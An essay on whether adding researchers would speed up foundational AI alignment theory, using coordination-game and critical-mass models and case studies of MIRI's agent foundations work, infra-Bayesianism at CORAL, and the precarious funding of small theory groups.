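Resolution will test whether more researchers speed up alignment theory, on a scale that nobody has tried in the field. At its launch, it planned to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, and a job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board describes it as growing to more than 60 in six months. Its research directors will have considerable freedom over what their groups study and whom they hire, which protects variety but might leave Resolution working as several small, separate institutes. The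 main sign of whether this happens will be how often one group's result changes what another group does. The speed of Resolution's progress will be harder to interpret, because it also relies heavily on AI to do research, which could make it fast even if its researchers don't build on one another's work.

### Waiting for others to join

A field can also stay small because everyone who might join is waiting for everyone else. In a simple model, 20 mathematicians each decide, without knowing what the rest will do, whether to leave their jobs for foundational theory. Staying out is worth 1. Joining is worth 3 if at least 8 people join in total, because they will then have colleagues to talk to and readers for their papers. If fewer than 8 join, the field collapses and joining is worth 0.

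There are two stable outcomes. If all 20 join, each gets 3 and would lose by staying out. If nobody joins, each gets 1, and anyone who joined alone would get 0. Both are equilibria, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own decision. There is also an unstable equilibrium in which each person joins with a probability of about 30%. The mathematicians all prefer the outcome in which everybody joins, but their shared preference isn't enough to bring it about.

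Let *q* be the chance that at least seven of the other 19 join. Joining is worth 3*q* on average, so it beats staying out only if *q* is more than one third. Small differences in confidence that the others will join can change which choice is better. If each of them joins independently with a probability of 25%, *q* is about 17% and staying out is better, but at 40%, *q* rises to 69% and joining is better.

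Suppose a funder guarantees that anyone who joins will have a post worth 1 if too few others come. Joining is then worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, which is never less than 1, so it is no longer a risk. Someone who is certain that the others will stay away is still indifferent, but raising the guarantee to 1.1 makes joining better whatever the others do. All 20 should then join, and the funder pays nothing. Even if people misjudge the game, at most seven can claim the guarantee.

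Real guarantees would cost more, because a post has to last for years to be worth as much as a secure job. People also have different amounts to lose. For someone with a tenured position worth 2, joining without a guarantee makes sense only if *q* is more than two thirds, while for a new graduate whose alternative is worth 0.5, *q* only has to be more than one sixth. Resolution's $160 million grant gives its recruits a little of this protection, since a base of $108 million doesn't depend on how many people Resolution hires, but the grant doesn't guarantee any of them a post.

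Economists have studied similar arrangements called assurance contracts, in which people promise to contribute to a public good only if enough others do. Mathematicians could sign one under which they all move if eight sign and all keep their present jobs otherwise. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, pointed out that such contracts still allow an outcome in which nobody signs. If signing takes even a small effort, people who expect the contract to fail won't sign, and so it fails. Tabarrok's solution was to pay those who signed if the contract fails, which serves the same purpose as the guarantee of 1.1.

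Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas tested contracts of this type in experiments and found that they increased the provision of public goods. But a guarantee doesn't always work as well as it does in the game. When Tabarrok assumed that people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximising organiser set terms under which a large group's contract failed half the time. A charitable funder could offer more generous terms, but would also have to guess what mathematicians want.

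The game also leaves out free riding, because only those who join can get the payoff of 3. Tabarrok treats free riding as a separate problem from the fear of wasted effort. A town's dike also protects the people who didn't help build it. Similarly, a mathematician who mainly wants AI to be safe would benefit from other people's theorems without leaving a comfortable job. A guarantee removes the fear of wasted effort, but not the temptation to let others do the work.

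### Who goes first

In *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) used "critical mass" to mean the small minority who contribute heavily to a common cause while most people do little or nothing. They did not use it to mean a threshold. Whether this minority can start anything depends on what the early contributions achieve.

The main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that is about to lose its school. Each owner would lose $20,000 on average, and spending $100,000 on legal costs would certainly save the school. If the first few thousand dollars do most of the good, some owners will pay and the others will free ride. Contributions then tend to stop before success is certain, because each one adds less than the one before. If the early money does almost nothing and the later money matters most, nobody starts contributing, so there are no contributions to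 free ride on.

In one version, the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points. An owner would have to value the school at more than $641,026 to give that $10,000 alone. With an all-or-nothing agreement covering the whole $100,000, anyone who valued the school at more than $10,000 would give the same amount. This is why Oliver and colleagues thought such agreements matter most when start-up costs are high.

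In foundational theory, somebody may well have to find the definitions, write the textbooks and train newcomers before most people can contribute much. But the field could also be like the imagined history of psychology, in which a few founders made the easy discoveries. In that case each new researcher adds less than the last, and there is no critical mass to reach. Studies of how mathematicians' output changes with the size of their group give more direct evidence on this than any model can.

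Collective action is more likely to start when people differ in their interest and resources, because a few of them might be willing to go first. A group in which everyone has the same modest interest and resources can't contain a critical mass in this sense. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that larger groups are more likely to include people willing to go first, and so to act, provided that the money or effort needed to produce the shared good doesn't rise much with the number who share it. Proving a theorem takes the same work however many people use it, so it could be worth telling thousands of mathematicians about the field even if nearly all of them would never join.

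Whether a field grows can also depend on small differences in how many others each person waits for before joining. In Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes as the starting point for much later theory about crowds, each person acts once a certain number of others have. Suppose one of the 20 mathematicians will join unprompted, another will join after one person has, another after two, and so on up to 19. All 20 join. If the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only the first person joins. Someone who counted the members of the two fields would conclude that mathematicians liked one and had no interest in the other, although the only difference was that one person waited for one more mathematician to join.

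The models of Oliver and colleagues assume that everybody knows what each contribution will achieve and how much others have already given, but no mathematician knows whether foundational theory needs 8 people or 80. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, by Oliver and Marwell, found that most articles citing their work did so gratuitously or took only a single point from it, so the popularity of the phrase "critical mass" isn't evidence that the theory applies.

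A funder could test the waiting explanation fairly cheaply. It could offer some mathematicians an agreement to move only if enough others do, offer others the same agreement with a guaranteed post, and compare how many sign. If almost nobody signed even with the guarantee, something other than fear of being alone would be keeping them away.

### Newcomers with different assumptions

If a field needs new ideas, who joins may matter more than how many do. When MIRI (2024) announced its turn to policy in its *Mission and Strategy Update*, a commenter replied that very few people, perhaps 10 to 20, had tried to find original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. Like Matt MacDermott, the commenter found the small number encouraging, and thought a solution within ten years was possible. The commenter wanted more people working in ways that were "ontologically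 decorrelated", meaning that their ideas about what kinds of things exist in the problem don't all come from the same source.

The ten approaches from before each had a 10% chance of working, and together they had a 65% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that all ten depend on a single assumption, which has a 20% chance of being right, and that each approach has a 50% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that any of them works falls to just under 20%. Ten more researchers with the same assumption would hardly change this, while one with a different assumption and the same 10% chance would raise it to 28%.

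The commenter's historical example is the ether, the medium through which late nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. They spent decades looking for it because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity but never gave up the older notions of space and time, even after Albert Einstein published the theory. This is a good example of what can happen, but for each person who succeeded as Einstein did, there may have been many others with unusual assumptions who were simply wrong.

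Soares describes leaders whose work never overlaps, while the commenter describes leaders who think too much alike. Both could be right, since two programmes can use different mathematics and still share a mistaken idea of what an agent is. That would be the worst combination, because the leaders couldn't use each other's results and might all fail for the same reason.

The field has grown since the commenter wrote, but in June 2026 the post *PSA* still listed only ARC, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals as working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A reply that included incremental work on current models put the number at a few hundred. Neither the list nor the reply contradicts the estimate of 10 to 20, which covered only people who start new lines of attack. That number could stay the same even if a hundred more people joined the field.

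The newcomers who would add most to the variety of approaches are the hardest for existing researchers to teach, hire or judge, and they are unlikely to speed up anyone else's programme. A field could try many approaches first and then move people to whichever does best, but this only works if researchers can recognise early success and are willing to leave their own ideas for someone else's. Soares's experience gives reason to doubt that they would be willing.

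Researchers could check for shared assumptions by listing what each agenda takes for granted and seeing whether the same obstacles have stopped several agendas. The list would probably miss some of the most important assumptions, because people often don't notice the assumptions they share. Researchers could also see whether people from other fields, such as biology or economics, produce results that established theorists use.

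## One institute's record: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013 to 2024

MIRI has the longest record of any group in foundational theory, and for three years its leaders forecast their own progress and then published their scores. The record covers two programmes that are easy to confuse. Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013 and lasted there until the team left in June 2024. MIRI's leaders started a separate programme in 2017, which relied heavily on software engineering, and gave up on it in 2020.

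### The turn to mathematics

Before 2013, MIRI put much of its effort into public outreach. MIRI (2013) announced a shift to mathematical research, partly because its leaders thought academics would take up mathematics more readily than speculative work on strategy. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without agreeing that it matters to the world. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Many of the institute's other questions were still too unclear to state mathematically, but its leaders hoped to turn all of them into mathematical problems eventually.

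MIRI hired slowly partly because it was, by its own description, "somewhat funding limited" at the time, and partly because its leaders wanted to learn cheaply how to produce this kind of research. A workshop for four to eight people cost about $5,000. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts 227 serious workshop applications between June and December 2013. By the end of the year, staff had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process, and 23 people had attended.

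The permanent team was much smaller, growing from three researchers to six during 2015 on a budget of $1.65 million. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) describes a research fellowship as a full-time permanent post, comparable to a faculty job. So a few theorists already had something close to a secure position, although in the autumn of 2016 the institute had only enough money to run for about 14 months (MIRI, 2016).

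### Logical induction

The main result of these years was about uncertainty in mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, nobody may be less sure of a statement's consequences than of the statement itself. If some distant digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, a standard definition of reasonably fast. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices from which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper proves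 that an algorithm can produce such prices for every sentence in a formal language, and that many features of good reasoning follow. For example, every price must eventually settle down. If one kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a single share at the low price and sell it at the high one. If no fast method predicts distant digits of π, the probability that such a digit is a 7 must approach 10%. The prices also come to reflect patterns among provable statements long before those statements could be proved.

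The theorem shows that this kind of reasoning is possible in principle, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and there is no computable limit on how long its probabilities take to become good. Nobody can direct it at a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. For agent foundations, the more serious gap is in reasoning about impossible situations. A program choosing between three actions will take only one, so to compare them it has to work out what would happen if its code gave an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that a logical inductor would give sensible answers in such cases. Theorists would still need an account of how agents should decide, and then a way to connect it to real AI systems. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using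 logical induction and weren't meant to. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements.

The result came quickly once Scott Garrabrant, who joined MIRI in December 2015, was working on it. Soares explains in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) that the institute had two requirements for good reasoning about mathematics. Each was fairly easy to meet alone, but the simple methods for meeting them seemed incompatible. Within about six months of MIRI describing the problem, Garrabrant found a way to meet both.

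Logical induction then helped with a second problem, Vingean reflection, which asks how an agent can trust a future self or successor whose reasoning it can't follow in detail. MIRI had made no major advance on it since late 2012. It had planned to cut back this work in 2016 because it thought other tools had to come first, and it later reported that logical induction was one of them. This is an example of serial time. Putting more people on Vingean reflection in 2014 might have achieved very little, though more people looking for tools might have found this one sooner.

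### Forecasts and results

From 2015 to 2017 Soares forecast MIRI's progress in each area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizeable), and he and Garrabrant later scored the results. Each score reflects the most important results of the year, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. MIRI afterwards merged some areas, which hid several misses in opposite directions, but MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) also gives figures for the original areas. In each cell the forecast comes first and the score second:

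| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance (staying safe despite designers' mistakes) | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right goals) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

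Eight of the 15 scores match the forecast, four are higher and three are lower. By these scores, MIRI's public theory advanced about as fast as MIRI expected, which doesn't fit the complaint that progress is slower than researchers expected. However, MIRI scored its own work, and a one-year forecast doesn't estimate how many years the whole theory will need.

All three shortfalls were in error tolerance and value specification, arguably the areas closest to making a real system safe. MIRI had planned to concentrate more on both in 2016, but the big results came where the researchers had found mathematics that worked. They may have been like John Wentworth's drunk, who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see, but it may just be that nobody can choose in advance which problem a new tool will solve.

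Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was less impressed. It asked its technical advisers and eight academics to review five of the results from 2015–16 that MIRI considered its best. It concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, but gave it a grant despite strong reservations. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more favorable. In *Stuff That's Happened*, he called *Logical Induction* a "major" paper on a question that readers of his blog kept raising. The foundation and MIRI may agree about what MIRI had proved, since researchers can make the "modest" progress they forecast and still disappoint a funder who hoped for more.

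In 2016 MIRI seems to have been shorter of people than of money. It raised $2.29 million and spent about $1.73 million, but its research team grew more slowly than planned. It also won a $75,000 grant for a joint project with a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, but the project collapsed because nobody filled the post in time. That year MIRI had also begun a research agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, led by Jessica Taylor. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the agenda's researchers moved to other projects in 2017, and MIRI reduced its work on the subject, which it had found less tractable than its other agendas. With so few people on an agenda, it is hard to know whether it stopped because the problems were too hard or because the people left.

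### The programme that began in 2017

MIRI's senior staff changed their plans in 2017 partly because they now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, sooner than before. The change was modest, and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But expecting AGI sooner made slow research less attractive, and MIRI began exploring new directions in private.

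The most ambitious aim was to find a new basis for optimisation to replace gradient descent, which produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally widely useful method that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. Researchers also wrote software, often in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about alignment. Soares called the purpose of all this "deconfusion", by which he meant reaching the point where one can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Agent foundations researchers had the same purpose but worked mostly with pen and paper.

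MIRI expected the new work to speed up as it hired more people, even though Soares doubts that the efforts of research leaders add up. He wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. The new work made it clearer what to do next, so good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Soares also thought that stating the alignment problem precisely was probably a serial task, because some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. Hiring could still speed up such a task if engineers made each step shorter.

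The hiring went roughly to plan. In December 2017, MIRI planned to add around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). Its fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target, and over the whole year it raised $5.85 million and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42% of the contributions came in cryptocurrency, during a boom that MIRI could not count on recurring. Two years later, it had added eight research staff (MIRI, 2019). A ninth was due in February 2020 and would bring the research team to 20, including people who worked on agent foundations and people who worked on other subjects. MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

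Outsiders could contribute very little. From 2018 MIRI kept most new results private unless it decided to release them. Its leaders worried that an insight about safe AI might also help someone build dangerous AI, and researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider publication. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to attract and assess recruits, get useful criticism and convince donors. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), one reader planning a dissertation in the area feared spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another pointed out that future recruits prepare by reading an institute's published work.

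This makes the programme a poor test of critical mass in a field. In a larger field, outside researchers find an institute's mistakes, use its results and sometimes join it already trained, but MIRI had largely given up these benefits. The programme is a better test of whether a well-funded institute can solve a very hard problem by adding staff.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares said the year's progress had been "slower than expected", though he had "a sense of steady progress". He felt that the researchers were becoming less confused each week. For instance, they might notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner, but still expected them "reasonably soon".

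A year later, Soares wrote in the update published by MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know why it had failed, and gave three possible causes:

1. MIRI might have carried out the project badly.
2. The subject might be inherently difficult.
3. The underlying theory might be flawed.

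The list of causes doesn't include a shortage of people or money. Bad execution could include hiring the wrong people, or too few of the right ones, but Soares didn't suggest either. The other two causes fit the view that the slowness comes from the research itself.

MIRI's leaders lost hope partly because they felt the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult they thought alignment was. Soares argued that in that situation it is better to give up and look for a plan with a real chance of finishing. He still had some hope for the theory, and some of the staff kept trying to rescue the project while others left. MIRI might well have continued if there had been no deadline, so one can't conclude that the approach was a dead end.

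The change from "steady progress" to "largely failed" within a year should also worry anyone who funds long-horizon work. Soares knew the project as well as anyone and had honestly reported his disappointment at the lack of results, but his feeling of becoming less confused was a poor guide to whether he would still believe in the project a year later. Funders who support researchers through years without results can't rely on the researchers' own sense of progress either.

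MIRI's leaders stopped because they no longer believed in the project. They had enough money, and their funders were still willing to pay. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over three times what it spent in 2017, partly because it moved staff and took precautions during the pandemic. By December it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. This was roughly $1 million less than its expected spending, but MIRI felt secure enough to cancel its usual winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $7.7 million grant that year, nearly three times its 2019 grant.

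### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

Work on agent foundations continued alongside the failed programme. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent and its environment without fixing the boundary between them in advance. Vanessa Kosoy, then a MIRI research associate, was developing infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. MIRI called the two projects its most interesting public work of the year. In 2021 and 2022, while MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan, the agent foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

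In January 2024 the institute made policy and communications its main priorities, ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also responded better to warnings about AI than the leaders expected. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence and should enhance it first, which implies that doubling the number of theorists would not solve the problem.

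In a footnote to the same announcement, MIRI published a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who supported a short-term push for regulation but thought that research was the institute's greater strength over the longer term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to do experiments. The dissent favoured technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and that would be useful sooner than agent foundations research as it stood. Thiergart hoped that the institute's experience with agent foundations could supply theoretical frameworks for this work.

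The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, and its members planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. The leaders had considered changing what the team worked on, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal status but raised its own money, but decided that a separation made more sense. They praised the team's work and gave no sign that it had fallen short of its own goals.

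A lack of money doesn't explain this decision either. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough to operate for just over two years. It could have kept a small team of theorists for much longer if its leaders had thought the work would matter.

### How much weight the record can bear

MIRI's record is much stronger evidence of slow progress for the 2017 programme than for agent foundations. MIRI's leaders said that results from the 2017 programme came later than they expected. Their public forecasts for agent foundations roughly came true, and that work later looked too slow because of what they believed about AI.

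Shorter forecasts explain this only partly, because much of the time had simply passed. If the 2017 statement meant roughly even odds of AGI by 2035, about 18 years remained. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median was nine years, or about 2032. Of the nine years lost, six had passed since 2017 and three came from the earlier forecast date. The calculation is only a rough guide, since "medium-to-high probability" is vague and the leaders may have been more pessimistic than the poll. But any programme that needs decades will look worse each year that it doesn't finish, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

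The evidence on critical mass is mixed. The 2017 programme had money and met most of its hiring target, but that wasn't enough. Agent foundations never had a comparable trial. The closest was in 2015, when the team grew from three people to six. One of the newcomers, Garrabrant, produced the most important result in the team's history the following year. This supports hiring more theorists, but it is one episode, and it may show the value of finding Garrabrant more than of having six people. A team of twelve without him might have done less. For the same reason, the fact that MIRI stopped is weak evidence about what a larger agent foundations team would have achieved.

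MIRI gave a few theorists roughly the secure positions that people in the field now ask for. Garrabrant stayed for about eight and a half years and could work on problems that might yield no results for several years. But the "permanent" positions were only secure for as long as two senior colleagues thought the work could succeed in time. When they changed their minds, the team lost its place at MIRI for a reason that had little to do with its results. A tenured professor could have ignored them. The case gives some support to the complaint that secure positions are scarce, since even the permanent jobs at the best-known institute depended on its strategy. It doesn't show that insecurity slowed the research while those jobs lasted.

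It's harder to say how far the research itself was to blame. Two of Soares's three possible causes concern the research, but he couldn't choose between them, and nobody outside MIRI can check because most of the work from 2017 to 2020 is still private. If MIRI published a detailed account of what its researchers tried and where they got stuck, other theorists could judge whether the idea was wrong or a different team might have made it work. The original worry that publishing could help people build dangerous AI may still apply to some of the work, but it's hard to see how it could apply to all of a project that its own leaders think largely failed.

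## Small theory groups and how they are paid

Much of the remaining work on foundational theory happens in groups far smaller than MIRI. Several of them depend on grants that last about a year, so their records show what researchers can do without even the conditional security that MIRI offered.

Vanessa Kosoy leads research at one of the smallest theory groups, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She posted an appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The appeal was for money to pay a third researcher to join her and Alex Appel for about a year, and it raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing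 Fund. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their money to Kosoy personally.

The appeal is undated, but Manifund had marked it as unfunded by March 2026, so the figures probably describe 2024 or 2025. CORAL has since found help elsewhere. In an October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, who both give CORAL as an affiliation, thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving, which wasn't one of the five earlier sources. The failed appeal is therefore weak evidence of what funders in general thought of the group, but it does show how precarious its funding was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025, which would pay for about four months at the earlier rate of spending.

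### Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 to 2026

CORAL works mainly on infra-Bayesianism, which Appel and Kosoy introduced in August 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case among a set of possibilities.

The hard part is learning from observations without abandoning good plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, and can win $1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black is better because it wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, while planning to guess red might win with only 30.

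If the ball isn't yellow and the agent updates each possible mix separately by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero because all 60 non-red balls might have been yellow. A cautious agent would switch to red and drop the better plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how infra-Bayesianism avoids this. Each possibility is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount of value. The agent scores a plan with payoff *f* by the lowest value of

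λE_μ[*f*] + *b*

across all the pairs. When an observation rules something out, the agent moves the value it expected from that outcome into *b*. In the urn, a mix with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, and the agent credits that mix with the 2/3 of a dollar it expected from them. Guessing black then scores 2/3 in every mix, while guessing red can score as little as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking. If there is only one possibility, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

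It took several years to get from this rule to theorems about how well an agent can learn. The most recent results are about bandits, problems named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option (an "arm"), sees an outcome and collects a reward. In the robust version, the true hypothesis only limits what can happen, and an adversary chooses anything within the limits. Let *V*\* be the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in each round. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is

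*R* = *TV*\* − (the learner's expected total reward).

In 2024 Kosoy proved that a learner can keep regret to about √*T* over *T* rounds for a large class of these problems. Ignoring constants, total regret over a million rounds would be about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds for a wider class that includes simple reinforcement learning, where every state of the environment can be listed in a table. In June 2025 Kosoy announced another paper, on a related form of learning in which more than one answer can be right.

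The bandit and decision-making results didn't limit how much computing the learner would need. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave a fast algorithm for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the rewards are linear. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible and plays the arm with the best worst case. When the outcomes contradict the estimate, the learner enlarges it and chooses again. This can happen only about log *T* times, so the learner spends most of its time on arms that do nearly as well as the best guarantee.

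Their first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of about *T*^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds. A better version drops an arm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces regret to about √*T*, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement by working from notes the two researchers had built up over a few months, and the researchers had proved most of the rest themselves.

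Kosoy and Pathak also showed that the special case is narrow. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast algorithm. In some cases, finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. They call the result "a small step" towards what alignment needs.

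CORAL's researchers took about six years to get from the first definitions to a fast algorithm for one convenient case. Two people working on nothing else would have spent about 12 person-years on this, but the researchers also did other work. In November 2021, for instance, Kosoy published a long extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Some of the steps had to come in order, since it makes little sense to look for a fast way of reaching √*T* before knowing that √*T* is possible. But the first bandit theorem might have been possible before 2024.

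### Kosoy's case for more theorists

Kosoy thinks more people would help a great deal. While recruiting for a summer fellowship in 2026, she said her agenda had many research directions that people could start immediately and pursue in parallel. In terms of Amdahl's law, she thinks the sequential fraction of her programme is now fairly small. This is plausible for a theory that already has its basic definitions, though recruiting gave her reasons to be optimistic.

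Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent through SPAR, a mentoring programme, with Paul Rapoport as their mentor. None of the 15 authors was from CORAL. They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. The agent learned to leave the $1,000, and in a second test it had a better worst case than a standard Bayesian agent. It can handle only very simple problems, where nothing carries over from one decision to the next. Still, these newcomers extended someone else's research agenda, which Nate Soares says research leaders rarely do.

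Kosoy has been looking for researchers for years. Her posts include two job advertisements and a prize in 2022, a MATS track in 2023 and a proposed mentorship programme in February 2025. CORAL still had two researchers by the time of the Manifund appeal, partly because the people she needs are hard to find. Applicants for the 2026 fellowship had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems, and the typical applicant was a doctoral student or postdoc. The first risk Kosoy listed in the appeal was failing to find a suitable researcher, and the second was hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

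The shortage of people is hard to separate from the shortage of money. The best fellows might get a paid post at CORAL afterwards, but only if there was funding for it. Someone with the right training and other offers has good reason to hesitate over a post like that. Kosoy told Petillo that she had spent years in the software industry and began this research in her free time. MIRI's support let her do more of it, and a Long-Term Future Fund grant later let her do it full-time. A mathematician without savings or a well-paid profession might not have been able to continue until then.

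### Abram Demski after MIRI

Abram Demski was on the agent foundations team that left MIRI in June 2024. A little over a month later, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that the discussions leading to the team's closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Applying for grants and looking for jobs then took up more. He still had no funding, but had mostly stopped worrying about it so that he could get back to work.

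Demski also opened a Patreon account, through which members of the public could pay him monthly. He said he would much rather have money from many people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level on offer, $50 a month. At that rate, a salary of $100,000 a year would take 167 supporters. Somebody soon signed up for $500, but Demski didn't expect Patreon to become his main income.

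He found funding for 2025 and then for 2026, and in January 2026 he was looking for funding for 2027. He had enough money to last beyond the grants, but he still had to find a new backer for each year's research.

Demski studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve a property such as safety, which amounts to asking when one intelligence can trust another. In a 2024 paper, he treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain and known. In a 2025 paper, he allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. This is more realistic, but he considers it an incremental improvement. In 2025 he also ran a project with four mentees, two of whom became co-authors of the 2024 paper, and wrote a blog post every day in November.

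Demski doesn't blame yearly grants for incremental papers. He went on with the research he had been doing at MIRI, and a second paper on a subject is often incremental wherever its author works. The clearest harm from insecure funding in his case is the time lost in 2024, though that happened mostly because one institution closed its team. A longer grant from a different funder might have prevented the loss.

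Leaving MIRI may have helped Demski by freeing him from its secrecy. He felt burned out by it and thought it slowed research significantly, because secret work gets less feedback. Since leaving, he has held some of his research meetings in public. He has also become more hopeful that theorists will soon be able to define alignment and corrigibility, mostly because of a theory of concepts by another researcher, Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's influence on Demski is a second small exception to Soares's rule that leaders' efforts don't combine.

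### AFFINE and the search for a shared home

Before the team left MIRI, some of its supporters were already trying to find it a new home. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the team that it would be healthier for the researchers to have their own institution, where they could raise their own money and choose their own problems without depending on an organisation that had lost faith in them. The supporter helped them look for a charity to handle their finances, but noted that the team had not yet chosen a leader or an agenda.

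Another supporter thought it would be a mistake to try hard for an agreed agenda, and better to start with an umbrella organisation that made it easy for individual researchers to collaborate. If they then converged on their own, that would be a good sign. The first supporter mostly agreed, and said a shared direction would be great if people wanted it, but not if they had to give up what each thought most promising. An umbrella organisation can save its members a lot of administration. But if Soares is right about research leaders, their work won't combine just because they belong to the same organisation.

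The result was the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and one of the people involved later wrote that researchers would probably go on applying separately. In the fund's 2025 round, 12 evaluators in three tracks estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and the investor Jaan Tallinn provided the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes these amounts for theorists:

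| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Average of all evaluators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
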